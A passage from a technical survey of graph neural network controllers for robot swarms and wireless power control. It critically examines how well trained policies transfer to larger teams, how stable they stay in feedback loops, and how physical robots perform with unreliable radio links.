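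| Network | 50 agents | 62 agents | 75 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCNN | 91 ± 8 | 92 ± 8 | 91 ± 5 | 94 ± 11 |
| Delayed aggregation | 89 ± 8 | 89 ± 16 | 89 ± 8 | 91 ± 15 |
| GRNN | 78 ± 3 | 76 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 | 77 ± 2 |

Tolstaya and colleagues designed delayed aggregation, in which each agent feeds its own sequence of delayed sums into an ordinary neural network.

The starting velocities lie between −3 and 3 m/s in each direction, so a team that did nothing would have an average squared gap of about 6 and a cost of about 1,200. The expert's cost is 52, nearly all of which comes from the simulation's acceleration limit of 10 m/s². Agents that adjusted their velocities at that limit until they matched the average would have a cost of about 48, whatever the team size.

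The GRNN's cost doesn't change with team size, and the GCNN's rises by 3, much less than its spread. Both networks also do well in absolute terms. In the longer paper, the agents' velocities at the end of a flight were typically within about 0.11 m/s of the average, with the team flying at around 3 m/s.

The linear graph filter had a cost of 440 on 50 agents, 406 on 62 and 456 on 75, with spreads of 63 to 88. It did not get clearly worse on the larger teams, so in that narrow sense it transferred. But its cost was about five times the GCNN's at every size, including the training size, so it transferred poor performance.

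The GRNN outperforms the GCNN partly because it has more weights. In the longer paper, a GRNN with 64 features and filters that reach two hops has 13,568 weights and a flocking cost 1.48 times the expert's, while the GCNN has 1,280 weights and a cost about 1.6 times the expert's. A GRNN with only 16 features has 1,088 weights, and its cost rises to 2.7 times the expert's. However, when Gama and colleagues raised the starting speeds, which made flocking harder for both networks, the GRNN's performance declined less than the GCNN's.

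Flocking is an easy test of transfer for two reasons. The first is that a network can do well without matching the expert. The expert's acceleration is N times the velocity gap, so for small gaps it reacts twice as strongly with 100 agents as with 50. With steps of 0.01 seconds, it removes half of a small gap per step with 50 agents and all of it with 100. With more than 200 agents, it would overshoot by more than the original gap and never settle. A network that had copied the 50-agent expert perfectly would therefore produce only about half the expert's acceleration on 100 agents when the gaps are small. This hardly affects the cost, which depends mostly on the first part of the flight, when the gaps are large and the acceleration limit applies in both cases.

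The second reason is that an agent lacks only the team's average velocity, which it can estimate from a sample. Suppose an agent hears from 20 others at the start. Its estimate is off by about 0.30 m/s in each direction in a team of 50, about 0.35 in a team of 100, and about 0.38 in a team of 1,000. Most of the error from seeing only part of the team is therefore already present at the training size.

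This estimate concerns the start of a flight. Over longer times, distant groups in a large flock may settle on different average velocities. Two groups whose velocities differ by 0.3 m/s drift apart by 0.6 metres in a two-second test, but by 18 metres in a minute if the messages between them don't bring their velocities together first. Gama and colleagues conclude that the controllers work on "at least 100 agents", but doubling the team in a two-second test is weak evidence about much larger flocks or longer flights.

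### Flocking by camera

In a harder version of the task, the drones are not given exact positions and velocities. Hu, Gama and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Perception-Action-Communication Loops with Convolutional and Graph Neural Networks*, instead give each simulated drone four cameras. An image-processing network turns the pictures into 24 numbers, which the drone sends to its neighbours, and a graph neural network turns the information the drone has gathered into an acceleration. They train both networks together, by imitation, on teams of 50.

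Costs here are multiples of the expert's cost. Hu and colleagues observed that teams with a total cost below 3 had flocked by the end.

| Network | 50 agents | 60 agents | 75 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras with delayed aggregation | 2.24 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| Cameras with GRNN | 2.26 | 2.42 | 2.66 |

Going from 50 to 75 agents raises the cost by 8% for delayed aggregation and by 18% for the GRNN. (Other tables in the paper have the two 50-agent figures swapped, which changes little.) Hu and colleagues call the increase relatively small, and every team still counts as flocking. But the GRNN's cost rises steadily, by about 0.016 per extra agent, and at that rate it would pass 3 at about 96 agents. Delayed aggregation would pass 3 at somewhere around 150. These extrapolations use three points without error bars, so they show only that the margin isn't large.

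The GRNN transfers worst here, although it transferred best in the earlier study, so the flat line in that study isn't a general property of GRNNs.

One plausible cause is that the cameras are not limited by the communication radius. A drone in a team of 75 exchanges messages with about as many neighbours as before, but up to 74 other drones can appear in its pictures instead of 49. The graph part of the network therefore handles neighbourhoods like those in training, while the image part may receive more crowded pictures. Blurring the images on the original 50-agent teams did comparable harm, raising the costs to 2.54 and 2.61. Alternatively, the larger flock may be harder to control through short-range links. Hu and colleagues also built versions of both networks that receive exact positions and velocities, with costs of about 1.7 on 50 agents. Running those on 75 agents would have helped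 to separate the two explanations, but the paper gives results on larger teams only for the camera versions.

### Path planning on a bigger map

In Gama and colleagues' path-planning test, agents move on a grid in which 15% of the cells are obstacles. At each step an agent moves to an adjacent cell or stays where it is. The expert, Conflict-Based Search, finds the best collision-free paths for the whole team by searching through ways to resolve conflicts, which becomes very slow as the team grows. Each agent's controller first processes a local map with an ordinary image-processing network, then exchanges the results with nearby agents. The agents can exchange several messages before each move, so the graph stays fixed during the exchange and the messages aren't delayed as they are in the flocking task.

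Gama and colleagues trained on 10 agents on a 20 × 20 map. On new maps of the same kind, at least one agent failed to reach its goal in time in about 9% of runs with the GCNN, 10% with the GRNN and 13% with the linear filter, with a spread of 9 percentage points in each case. The runs also took 7% to 9% longer than the expert's. The linear filter does much better here than in flocking, probably because the image-processing network that feeds it is already nonlinear. The GRNN has no advantage over the GCNN, and Gama and colleagues suggest that what happened earlier matters less in path planning.

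Gama and colleagues then ran the same weights on a 50 × 50 map with 20 to 100 agents. Runs in which at least one agent failed became much more common as the team grew, though the researchers still consider the rate reasonable at 40 agents. Even in teams of 100, fewer than 3% of the agents failed.

These two results are compatible because a larger team has more agents that can fail. If each of 100 agents failed independently with probability 3%, about 95% of runs (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) would contain at least one failure. The next table gives the same calculation for the other team sizes and also lists the density of agents on the map.

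| Agents | Map | Agents per cell | Runs with a failure if 1% of agents fail | Runs with a failure if 3% of agents fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (training) | 20 × 20 | 0.025 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 50 × 50 | 0.008 | 18% | 46% |
| 40 | 50 × 50 | 0.016 | 33% | 70% |
| 60 | 50 × 50 | 0.024 | 45% | 84% |
| 80 | 50 × 50 | 0.032 | 55% | 91% |
| 100 | 50 × 50 | 0.040 | 63% | 95% |

The 1% column roughly describes the trained networks at their training size, where about one run in ten contains a failure. If each agent stayed that reliable, most runs with 100 agents would contain a failure. So a rising share of runs with a failure doesn't by itself show that the controller got worse.

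Failures are probably not independent, because two agents that block each other both fail. If failures always came in pairs, a 3% failure rate among 100 agents would mean an average of 1.5 blocked pairs per run, and about 78% of runs would contain at least one.

Agents also have to travel farther on the larger map. Two random cells are about 13 moves apart on average on a 20 × 20 grid and about 33 apart on a 50 × 50 grid, ignoring obstacles. If the risk per move stayed the same, an agent that fails 1% of the time on the small map would fail about 2.5% of the time on the large one. The failure rate of just under 3% with 100 agents is therefore close to what perfect transfer would give.

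The right measure depends on the use. If a stuck robot only delays its own delivery, 3% may be acceptable. If it blocks an aisle that the others need, the relevant measure is the share of runs without any failure, which falls quickly as the team grows unless the controller is almost perfect.

Gama and colleagues describe the controllers as successful with 40 agents, four times the training number. The density column shows, however, that 40 agents on the large map are more spread out than 10 on the small one, at 0.016 agents per cell compared with 0.025. Density reaches the training level at about 62 agents and is 60% above it at 100. The test therefore changes team size, map size and crowding together. The result at 40 agents shows that the network handles a longer trip in a larger but emptier space, which is a weaker finding than handling four times as many agents on the same map.

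### The smallest useful training team

Gama and colleagues also trained networks on teams of 4 to 16 agents and tested them all on teams of 40. Networks trained with fewer than some minimum number of agents transferred poorly, and above that minimum, training with more agents didn't reliably help. They don't state the minimum, but in their main experiment, training with 10 agents was enough for a test with 40.

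This is the most practically useful result of the path-planning study. The computation the expert needs rises steeply with the number of agents, so training with 16 agents when 10 would be enough wastes a lot of it.

The threshold may depend more on how often agents meet than on team size. A network learns to give way only from situations in which agents get in each other's way. A team of 4 has 6 pairs of agents that might meet, a team of 10 has 45 and a team of 16 has 120. If the maps were the same as in the main experiment, 4 agents on the small map have a density of 0.01 per cell, below the test's 0.016, and 8 agents have 0.02, above it. A threshold between 4 and 8 would then fit the idea that training has to be at least as crowded as the test. If so, training with 10 agents might not be enough for a much more crowded map. Training 4 agents on a map of about 160 cells, where they would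 be as crowded as 10 agents on the 20 × 20 map, would show whether crowding or team size matters.

### What made the transfer work

Gama and colleagues attribute their flocking results to permutation equivariance and stability. Hu and colleagues expected their controller to transfer for the same reasons, but elsewhere in their paper they credit the shared weights, as Tolstaya and colleagues do. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because every graph neural network tested has all three properties.

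Shared weights and equivariance are hard to separate even in principle, because a network is automatically equivariant if every agent applies the same weights and adds up its neighbours' messages. One way to separate them would be to give each agent a fixed random number as an extra input, which breaks equivariance but keeps the shared weights and local information. If the controller then failed on larger teams, equivariance would be part of the reason the original controller worked on them. None of these studies includes this test.

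The transfer paper by Ruiz and colleagues comes closest to testing stability. They trained flocking controllers on teams of 25 to 87 agents and ran them on 100. The gap between the cost on the training team and the cost on 100 agents shrank as the training team grew, and it was smaller for the GCNN than for the linear filter. But the linear filter is a poor baseline, because even when trained on 100 agents its cost was 19 times the expert's, with a spread of 21. The GCNN's cost was 1.46 times the expert's, with a spread of 0.01.

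Ruiz and colleagues then retrained the GCNN with a penalty on steep frequency responses, to encourage the gentle ones that the stability and transfer theorems both rely on. Memory limits restricted this test to teams of up to 62 agents. The penalised network transferred better, but only very slightly. They suggest that flocking doesn't need steep filters, since the agents are mostly averaging their velocities, so the unpenalised network had already learned gentle ones. If so, that network already met the theorems' condition, and the experiment can't show how much the condition contributed to transfer. It does show that making the filters gentler isn't the most important way to improve flocking controllers.

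Transue and Wang test a different symmetry. If we rotate a whole flock by 90 degrees, the accelerations from the expert's formula rotate by 90 degrees too. The network of Tolstaya and colleagues lacks this property because it treats the x and y components of a velocity as unrelated numbers. Even a network layer that adds a constant can break the symmetry. Doubling the vector (3, 4) gives (6, 8), and doubling its rotated copy (−4, 3) gives (−8, 6), which is (6, 8) rotated. If the layer also adds 1 to the first component, the results are (7, 8) and (−7, 6), which are no longer rotations of each other.

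Transue and Wang therefore drop the constants and use the same weight for both components. A single weight replaces each block of four that linked two input components to two output components, which accounts for their 75% reduction in weights. They also replace the usual nonlinear function, which acts on each component separately, with one that lengthens or shortens the whole vector according to its length.

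Their controller flocks about as well as the earlier ones with 70% less training data. Permutation symmetry seems likely to give a smaller reduction on an irregular graph, which may have no symmetries, whereas every flock can be rotated. All the networks they compare are permutation equivariant, so the study measures the benefit of adding rotation equivariance but not the benefit of permutation equivariance itself. Their theoretical bound on generalisation applies to new flocks of the same kind as those in training, so it does not guarantee performance on larger ones.

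Transue and Wang also replace the original design's sum over an agent's neighbours with a mean, which matters when the team size changes. If six neighbours all fly 1 m/s faster than the agent, the sum is 6 m/s, and the network can learn to multiply it by one sixth. With twelve such neighbours, the same weight gives a correction of 2 m/s instead of 1 m/s, and the agent overshoots.

Overshooting of this kind only arises if the larger team is also denser, so it matters whether a flocking test keeps the density fixed. Hu and colleagues keep it fixed by starting a team of N agents in a disc with a radius of √N metres, which gives 0.32 agents per square metre at every size. Gama and colleagues place the agents at random in a circle and don't say whether the circle grows with the team. If it grew enough to keep the density fixed, we would expect the flat costs from the argument about identical neighbourhoods.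 If the circle stayed the same size, each agent had about twice as many neighbours in the team of 100. The sums in its input would then have been up to twice as large, and up to four times as large after one hop, so a flat cost would be a much stronger result.

Extra neighbours also make the task easier. In the camera study, lengthening the radio range from 1.5 to 2 metres raises the average number of neighbours from about two to about four when agents are placed at random. With the number of agents unchanged, the longer range cut the delayed-aggregation network's cost from 2.26 to 1.77, a reduction almost three times as large as the increase from adding 25 agents. A test that lets density rise with team size could therefore show no loss in performance even if the larger team were harder to control.

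## Simulated networks trained without an expert

Imitation learning requires a good expert to copy. For flocking, a short formula can serve as the expert, but most team tasks have no such formula, and the path-planning expert becomes too slow as the team grows. The alternative is to train the network directly on the objective. In reinforcement learning, the agents try actions and receive rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. If researchers know the equations of the system, they can instead simulate it and adjust the weights by gradient descent on a loss computed from the simulated run.

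### Covering landmarks and forming polygons

Agarwal, Kumar and Sycara (2019), in *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams*, used reinforcement learning on three tasks for simulated robots in a square two units wide:

- Coverage: M agents must end up at M different landmarks, and nobody tells them who goes where.
- Formation: M agents must form a regular polygon with M corners around one landmark.
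- Line: M agents must spread out evenly between two landmarks.

Each agent knows where the landmarks are and exchanges three rounds of messages with its teammates. It combines the messages by attention, an average with trained weights that add up to 1. In one version all agents can communicate, and in the other only those within one unit of each other can. Agarwal and colleagues trained on teams of five and ran the same trained network on teams of two to eight. The table shows how often the whole team succeeded, in percent.

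| Task | Communication | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (training) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Everyone | 89 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 83 | 65 | 41 |
| Coverage | Within one unit | 84 | 92 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 74 |
| Formation | Everyone | 1 | 9 | 98 | 100 | 91 | 21 | 1 |
| Formation | Within one unit | 1 | 68 | 99 | 99 | 34 | 30 | 8 |
| Line | Everyone | 0 | 0 | 57 | 99 | 81 | 45 | 16 |
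| Line | Within one unit | 0 | 16 | 76 | 99 | 45 | 16 | 8 |

Coverage transfers fairly well, but formation and line fail quickly as the team grows or shrinks, probably because the correct positions in these two tasks depend on M. Neighbours on a regular polygon sit 72° apart with five agents, 60° apart with six and 45° apart with eight. On the line, the gap is a quarter of the total length with five agents and a seventh with eight. A policy that learns the five-agent spacing is wrong at every other size, and training on five agents alone doesn't require it to learn anything more general. Attention may make this worse because its output, like a mean, doesn't reflect the number of teammates. In the coverage task, the landmarks mark the right positions, so an agent doesn't need to know the team size.

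Short-range communication helps coverage on larger teams, probably because it keeps each agent's input closer to its training inputs. It hurts the formation and line tasks with six agents, where each agent needs information about the whole team. The square stays the same size, so a team of eight is 60% denser than a team of five, and the experiment can't separate the effect of team size from that of density.

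A transferred policy can beat one trained at the target size. Agarwal and colleagues also trained six agents from scratch on coverage with short-range communication, and these succeeded in 5% of runs, against 99% for six agents using weights trained with five. MADDPG, an established method that uses information from the whole team during training, reached 95% on coverage with three agents but failed completely on all three tasks with six. Training on a small team saves the expert's computation in imitation learning, but without an expert it can determine whether the agents learn the task at all. One reason large teams are harder to train is that all agents share a single reward, so the more agents there are, the harder it is to tell whose action earned it.

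Agarwal and colleagues also kept training as the team grew from 3 agents to 5, 7 and then 10. When all agents could communicate, the formation policy trained with up to seven agents needed only 100 more updates to reach a 100% success rate with ten. So the weights from a small team can be close to good weights for a larger one, even when they fail without further training. This is useful, but it isn't transfer with fixed weights.

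### A coordinate frame for each robot

*Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGO, a more recent controller that adds rotation symmetry. Each agent describes its surroundings in its own coordinates, with the x-axis along its direction of flight and the y-axis pointing to the side where the team's centre of mass lies. The network computes an action in these coordinates, and the agent rotates it back.

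For example, suppose an agent flies north and its only teammate is three metres to the east, at local coordinates (0, 3). If we rotate the whole scene a quarter turn to the left, the agent flies west and the teammate is three metres to the north, but the local coordinates stay the same. The network therefore chooses the same local action, which turns with the scene. The rotation-equivariant flocking controller of Transue and Wang needed special layers for this, whereas LEGO can use any ordinary network.

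The frame has some drawbacks. A stationary agent has no direction of flight, so it uses the global axes instead and loses the symmetry. The y-axis also flips when the centre of mass crosses the agent's line of flight. Most importantly, each agent needs every other agent's position to find the centre of mass, which is hard to arrange in a large team with short-range radios.

Wang and colleagues trained LEGO on a coverage task with four agents and four landmarks. The reward is minus the sum of the distances from each landmark to its closest agent, with a penalty for each collision, so scores closer to zero are better. They compared LEGO with a graph network that has no local frames, also trained on four agents, and with an ordinary network trained separately for each team size.

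| Agents | LEGO, trained on 4 | Graph network without local frames, trained on 4 | Ordinary network, trained at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10.6 | −38.0 | −9.2 |
| 3 | −23.8 | −95.3 | −43.4 |
| 4 | −44.0 | −134.6 | −135.0 |
| 5 | −79.8 | −199.9 | −216.3 |
| 6 | −114.6 | −241.2 | −378.0 |

At the training size, the plain graph network scores the same as the ordinary one, so permutation equivariance alone brought no measurable benefit there. With two agents, the plain graph network does four times worse than a network trained for two. This is some evidence that good transfer doesn't come from equivariance, but it isn't a clean test because LEGO also uses a more powerful attention network than the plain graph network does.

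The ordinary network in the table is a weak baseline for the larger teams, so LEGO's apparent success at every size needs a stronger comparison. A better baseline is LEGO trained briefly on four agents and then for longer at the target size. On six agents, this version scored −99.6 and the policy trained only on four agents scored −113.4, a difference of 14%. On eight agents, the scores were −150.7 and −239.7, a difference of 59%. Transfer therefore loses little performance on a team half as large again, but a substantial amount on one twice as large. The transferred policy still did better on eight agents than LEGO trained there from scratch, which scored −360.3.

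### How small errors grow in a feedback loop

A controller's output affects its next input, so the controlled system also needs closed-loop stability, which means that it stays near its target over time. A network can be stable to graph changes without providing this. For example, a network that always outputs zero is unaffected by any change to the graph, but it does nothing to stop a system that is drifting away from its target.

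Small changes can also turn a good controller into a bad one. Suppose a single number x measures the distance from the target, and that it evolves as

x(t+1) = 1.5·x(t) + u(t).

Without control, the error x grows by half at every step, so x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), where u is the control input. A trained network outputs u = −0.52x, which gives x(t+1) = 0.98x(t), and the error slowly dies out. If the graph then changes a little and the network outputs u = −0.47x instead, its output has changed by only 5% of x, well within the kind of bound that the stability theorems provide. But the system becomes x(t+1) = 1.03x(t), and the error grows. After 100 steps, the error is 13% of its starting value on the original graph and 19 times its starting value on the changed one.

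For moving robots, the controller's errors also feed back through the graph, because they change which robots are connected. If two robots with a radio range of 2 metres are 1.99 metres apart, an error that moves them two centimetres farther apart removes the edge between them. If edges have weight 1, S then changes by 1, which is too large for the bounds to rule anything out. The small-change theorems assume a slight change to the graph from outside, but here the controller's own errors can change it a lot.

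### Linear systems with a quadratic cost

Closed-loop stability is easiest to study when the system is linear. Gama and Sojoudi (2021), in *Distributed Linear-Quadratic Control with Graph Neural Networks*, consider a network in which node i has a state xᵢ and takes an action uᵢ, and the states evolve as

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t).

The cost is the sum of the squared states and actions over time, so a good controller brings the states to zero without large actions. If one computer has information from every node, the best controller is a known linear formula. If each node can use only information from nearby nodes, the problem is intractable in general and the best controller may be nonlinear. Gama and Sojoudi therefore use a graph neural network and train it without an expert, by gradient descent on the cost of simulated runs.

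They prove that the closed loop is stable if

‖A‖ + C·‖B‖ < 1,

where C is a limit on how much the network can lengthen its input. The argument takes one line. The action has length at most C‖x(t)‖, so the next state has length at most (‖A‖ + C‖B‖)‖x(t)‖, and if that factor is below 1 the state shrinks at every step.

The condition is far too strict to certify a useful controller. In the simulations, ‖A‖ is 0.995 and ‖B‖ is 1, so C has to be below 0.005, and the action could never exceed half a percent of the state. The proof allows for the worst case, in which every action pushes the state away from the target, so the condition is just as strict for a controller that pushes toward it. The condition also requires ‖A‖ < 1, so the system must already settle without a controller. Gama and Sojoudi acknowledge this and suggest stabilising the system by other means first.

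They also bound the effect of errors in the description of the system. If S, A and B each change by at most ε, the state at time t changes by at most a constant times

t·ξ^(t−1)·ε·‖x(0)‖,

where ξ is the larger value of ‖A‖ + C‖B‖ on the two systems. The constant grows with √N, as in the earlier stability bounds. With ξ = 0.9, the factor t·ξ^(t−1) peaks at about 3.9 after nine or ten steps and then falls to zero. With ξ = 1.05 it is already about 546 at step 50. Whether a small change stays small therefore depends mainly on closed-loop stability.

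Gama and Sojoudi trained controllers in simulation on one system and ran them on slightly altered ones. Without a penalty in training, the controller stabilised 55% of runs. A penalty on the slope of the frequency response, which the theorems about graph changes depend on, raised this to about 92% for changes of size 0.01 and 80% for changes of size 0.1. A penalty on the size of the response worked better, stabilising all runs for changes below 0.05 and 90% at 0.1. So limiting the slope makes a controller less sensitive to the graph, but limiting the size of its response does more to keep the loop stable.

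On the original 50-node systems, the trained network's cost was 1.105 times a theoretical lower bound for controllers that use local information. A controller with a separate small network at each node did slightly better, at 1.100, but it needed 3,200 weights, compared with 80 for the graph neural network. With no controller the cost was 1.60.

Gama and Sojoudi then tested the weights on systems of up to 100 nodes and found that the graph neural network adapted well, while the separate networks, which had to be copied to new nodes, did not. An earlier version, *Graph Neural Networks for Distributed Linear-Quadratic Control* (Gama and Sojoudi, 2020), reported the same result after training on 20 nodes and testing on up to 100.

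The costs on larger systems in the 2021 test are a reason for caution because they include only the runs that stayed stable. A controller could lose control of half its runs and still look good on the rest. Gama and Sojoudi saw this happen with altered systems, where some controllers seemed to improve as the changes grew because only the easy runs stayed stable.

The other reason is that A and B have the same eigenvectors as S, which suits graph filters because the part of the state along each eigenvector then evolves separately. If A and B multiply that part by a and b, a linear filter makes the combined factor a + b·h(λ), and training only has to find a suitable h(λ). When the 2020 study used a random A unrelated to the graph, every local controller failed once ‖A‖ exceeded 0.8. Real power grids or robot teams probably fall between these two cases, because their dynamics follow the connections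 but not through a single matrix.

### Stability for any weights

One way to avoid the strict condition is to design the controller so that no choice of weights can make the loop unstable. Cao and Furieri (2025) do this in *Distributed Control of Network Systems* by splitting each action into a magnitude and a direction.

Each agent's action is a magnitude times a direction. The magnitude depends only on disturbances. At each step, the agent computes the disturbance as the difference between its state and the state that a model of the system predicted. The initial state counts as the first disturbance. A graph neural network processes the disturbances and feeds them into a memory that fades over time. A separate graph neural network takes the states as input and produces the direction, which is drawn at random with components between −1 and 1.

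If the disturbances fade out, so does the magnitude. The direction can only shrink the action, so the action fades out too, whatever the agents see and however badly they have been trained. Cao and Furieri assume that the system settles by itself once the actions and disturbances fade, so the whole loop is stable. In their tests, a simple base controller makes the system settle by pulling each robot towards its goal. Untrained policies brought teams of one to ten agents to rest, while an untrained graph neural network without these safeguards did not.

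Under this guarantee, the trained part of the controller can weaken over time. Suppose the memory keeps 90% of its content per step and the only disturbance is at the start. By step 50, the largest possible action is 0.5% of its initial size. If two robots then block each other, the trained part can do almost nothing to separate them. The guarantee also requires an accurate model, because any model error becomes part of the computed disturbance. That error depends on the states and actions, so it brings back the feedback that the design was meant to remove.

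Cao and Furieri also bound the total difference between the trajectories before and after a change to the communication graph and the weights. The bound shows that no finite change to the graph can make the system unstable, and that the two trajectories eventually meet. It does not guarantee that small changes have small effects, because it is above zero even if nothing changes. This is because two runs of the same policy draw different random directions.

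The trajectory bound compares graphs of the same size, but the design's stability guarantee itself applies to a team of any size. It doesn't guarantee good performance. To measure that, Cao and Furieri trained teams of five to reach goals without colliding, and tested them on teams of up to ten. The team's total reward rose from 274 with five agents to 503 with ten, but only because the total adds up the agents' rewards. The reward per agent fell:

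| Policy | 5 agents (training) | 7 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 54.8 | 53.0 | 50.3 |
| Without the stabilising parts | 40.7 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
| Full design, trained with an ordinary network as critic | 30.0 | 27.3 | 24.6 |

The critic is a network that estimates future rewards and is used only during training. All three policies lose about five points per agent when the number of agents rises from five to ten, so the stabilising design performs better at every size but doesn't seem to transfer much better. Part of its advantage may come from the base controller, which already steers each robot towards its goal. Cao and Furieri removed that controller and the magnitude term together, so their test doesn't show which one mattered more.

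### A collision certificate for any team size

Closed-loop stability doesn't prevent collisions on the way to the target. To prevent them, engineers use a control barrier function, a function h of the state that is positive or zero only in safe states. The controller must never let h fall faster than a rate proportional to h. If h is a robot's distance to a wall and the constant is 1 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 m/s from 1 metre away but only 0.1 m/s from 10 centimetres, so it never reaches the wall.

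*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains one graph neural network to compute such a function for each agent from the agents and obstacles it can sense, and a second to choose the actions. The paper proves that one valid function keeps a team of any size free of collisions, provided that the team starts in a state that the function certifies. The proof relies on each agent having a limited number of neighbours, because agents that haven't collided can't overlap and only so many fit within sensing range. It also requires the function to ignore an agent at the edge of that range, so that its value doesn't jump when neighbours come and go. If the value stays at or above zero between two such changes, it therefore stays there when the neighbours change.

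This is a rare theorem that covers both feedback and team size. But it assumes that the function is valid for every neighbourhood, and training only checks the condition on sampled states. Zhang and colleagues trained on eight agents, so an agent never sensed more than seven others. In their two-dimensional tests, more than 80 robots could fit within sensing range without touching. They say it is difficult, if not impossible, to verify the learned networks formally. The guarantee therefore applies to an ideal function, and experiments are needed to show how close the trained one comes to it.

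Two sets of tests show how much the results depend on density. In tests with obstacles, the area grew with the team, so an agent in two dimensions had about 0.8 others in range on average with either 256 or 1,024 agents. At both sizes, over 98% of the agents reached their goals without a collision. In tests without obstacles, the area stayed fixed while the team grew to 1,024. In the most crowded two-dimensional tests, each agent had about 12 others in range on average, compared with about 0.3 in training. Zhang and colleagues report a safety rate above 80% with more than 1,000 agents, so up to 200 agents could still have collided.

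The share of agents that reached their goals also fell in the crowded tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that deadlocks were the reason, since their controller only makes small corrections to a simple go-to-goal rule that can't resolve them. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers safety but not whether agents reach their goals. A competing graph network trained by reinforcement learning, InforMARL, got nearly all its agents to their goals but had more collisions.

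GCBF+ still relies partly on an expert. During training, a solver with information about the whole team finds the actions that satisfy the safety condition while staying closest to the go-to-goal rule, and the network learns to copy them. The solver uses the current version of h, so the expert improves along with the network. This is feasible with eight agents, but a similar solver with hand-made functions exceeded the available computing power beyond 32 agents.

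### Power control in wireless networks

Transmitters that share a radio channel face a problem much like that of a robot team. Each transmitter sends data to its own receiver, and a higher power helps that receiver but disturbs all the others. If transmitter j reaches receiver i with strength gᵢⱼ, the power levels are pᵢ and the background noise is n, receiver i can receive data at a rate of

rᵢ = log₂(1 + gᵢᵢpᵢ / (n + Σ gᵢⱼpⱼ)), with the sum running over all j other than i.

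The usual objective is to choose the power levels that give the highest total rate, with a limit on each level. Training needs no expert because the total rate can be calculated in a simulation or measured in a real network.

The nodes of the graph are the transmitter–receiver pairs, and the edge weights are the interference strengths. Swapping the labels of two pairs swaps the matching rows and columns of g but leaves the total rate unchanged, so the best power levels should swap in the same way. Suppose the noise is 0.1, the power limit is 1 and the cross-interference is 0.4 in both directions. If pair 1 has a direct strength of 1 and pair 2 has 0.5, the best choice is to switch pair 2 off, which gives a total rate of 3.46, compared with 2.58 when both are on. If we swap the labels, pair 1 should be off instead. A permutation equivariant network automatically swaps its outputs to match.

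The doorway problem returns when the two pairs are identical. If both have a direct strength of 1, the best total is still 3.46, with one pair on and the other off. An equivariant network must give both pairs the same power, so it reaches at most 3.17. Real channels are never exactly identical, but when they are nearly so, the network can choose one pair over the other only if its output changes very sharply with small differences between them.

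*Optimal Wireless Resource Allocation with Random Edge Graph Neural Networks* (Eisen and Ribeiro, 2019) uses the interference strengths as the matrix S of a graph neural network. These strengths vary randomly as signals fade, hence "random edge" in the name. According to the tutorial *Science-Informed Design of Deep Learning With Applications to Wireless Systems* (2024), the network performs about as well as fully connected networks while using far fewer weights. Training doesn't require a formula for the rates, and it handles each constraint by adding a penalty whose weight increases while the network violates that constraint.

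The tutorial also reports that networks trained on 50 nodes stayed near-optimal on 75 to 100 nodes. This is encouraging, but it covers at most a doubling in size. The tutorial attributes the transfer to permutation equivariance, though equivariance alone cannot guarantee it.

### Objectives that change with the size of the network

Transfer is hard to judge when the objective is a sum over agents. The total reward rises with team size in Cao and Furieri's work and falls in Wang and colleagues', although in both the larger teams do somewhat worse for their size than the teams in training. Dividing the reward by the number of agents makes teams of different sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether the policy is still good, because the task may have become harder.

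In power control, for example, suppose all pairs transmit at full power with a direct strength of 1 and noise of 0.1, and each pair adds 0.02 of interference at every other receiver. With 50 pairs, each receiver gets a rate of 0.95 and the total is 47. With 100 pairs in the same area, each receiver gets 0.57 and the total is 57. The total rises by a fifth but each user's connection is 40% slower, even though the network's policy hasn't changed. If the 100 pairs instead cover twice the area, so that the extra ones are too far away to interfere, each rate stays at 0.95 and the total doubles.

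The best policy may also change with team size. In Wang and colleagues' coverage task, an agent gains by moving quickly to a landmark and loses by colliding. When a team grows from four to eight in an area of fixed size, each agent could hit seven others instead of three, while the gain from reaching a landmark stays the same. The larger team should therefore move more carefully, but weights trained on four agents reflect the balance that suits four. Imitation has a similar problem, but the acceleration limit mostly hid it in the flocking tests.

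With an expert, researchers can measure how far a transferred policy falls short by running the expert on the larger team, if they have enough compute. Without one, they can often compare it only with another trained policy. Direct training on large teams can do worse than transfer, so a transferred policy that beats a directly trained one may still be far from the best possible. The comparison is easier for wireless networks, because a standard optimiser can compute good power levels for any given network, and the ratio of the trained policy's total rate to the optimiser's stays meaningful at every size and density.

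## Physical robots and unreliable links

In simulation, one program usually computes every agent's output, so each message arrives intact and on time. Physical robots that run the network themselves send their messages by radio, which loses some and delays others. *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies* (Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues, 2021) describes the first graph neural network policy run on a team of physical robots in which each robot computed its own actions and sent its messages directly to the others.

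### Five robots and a narrow passage

In one experiment, five simulated robots learned through reinforcement learning to pass through a gap in a wall and regroup on the other side. Each robot knows its own position, velocity and goal but can't see the others, so it has to avoid them using the messages it receives from robots within 2 metres. The network uses a single round of messages, because each extra round would need another radio exchange before the robots could move.

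Five wheeled robots then did the same task on a laboratory floor. The researchers ran the same weights in several ways, 192 times each, to find out where performance was lost.

| How the policy ran | Runs in which all robots arrived without a collision | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 95.8% | 6.3 s |
| Real robots, one computer calculating all actions together | 90.1% | 9.1 s |
| Real robots, one computer running five separate copies out of step | 85.9% | 9.1 s |
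| Real robots calculating onboard, messages through a Wi-Fi router | 59.4% | 9.8 s |
| Real robots calculating onboard, messages sent directly | 70.3% | 9.9 s |

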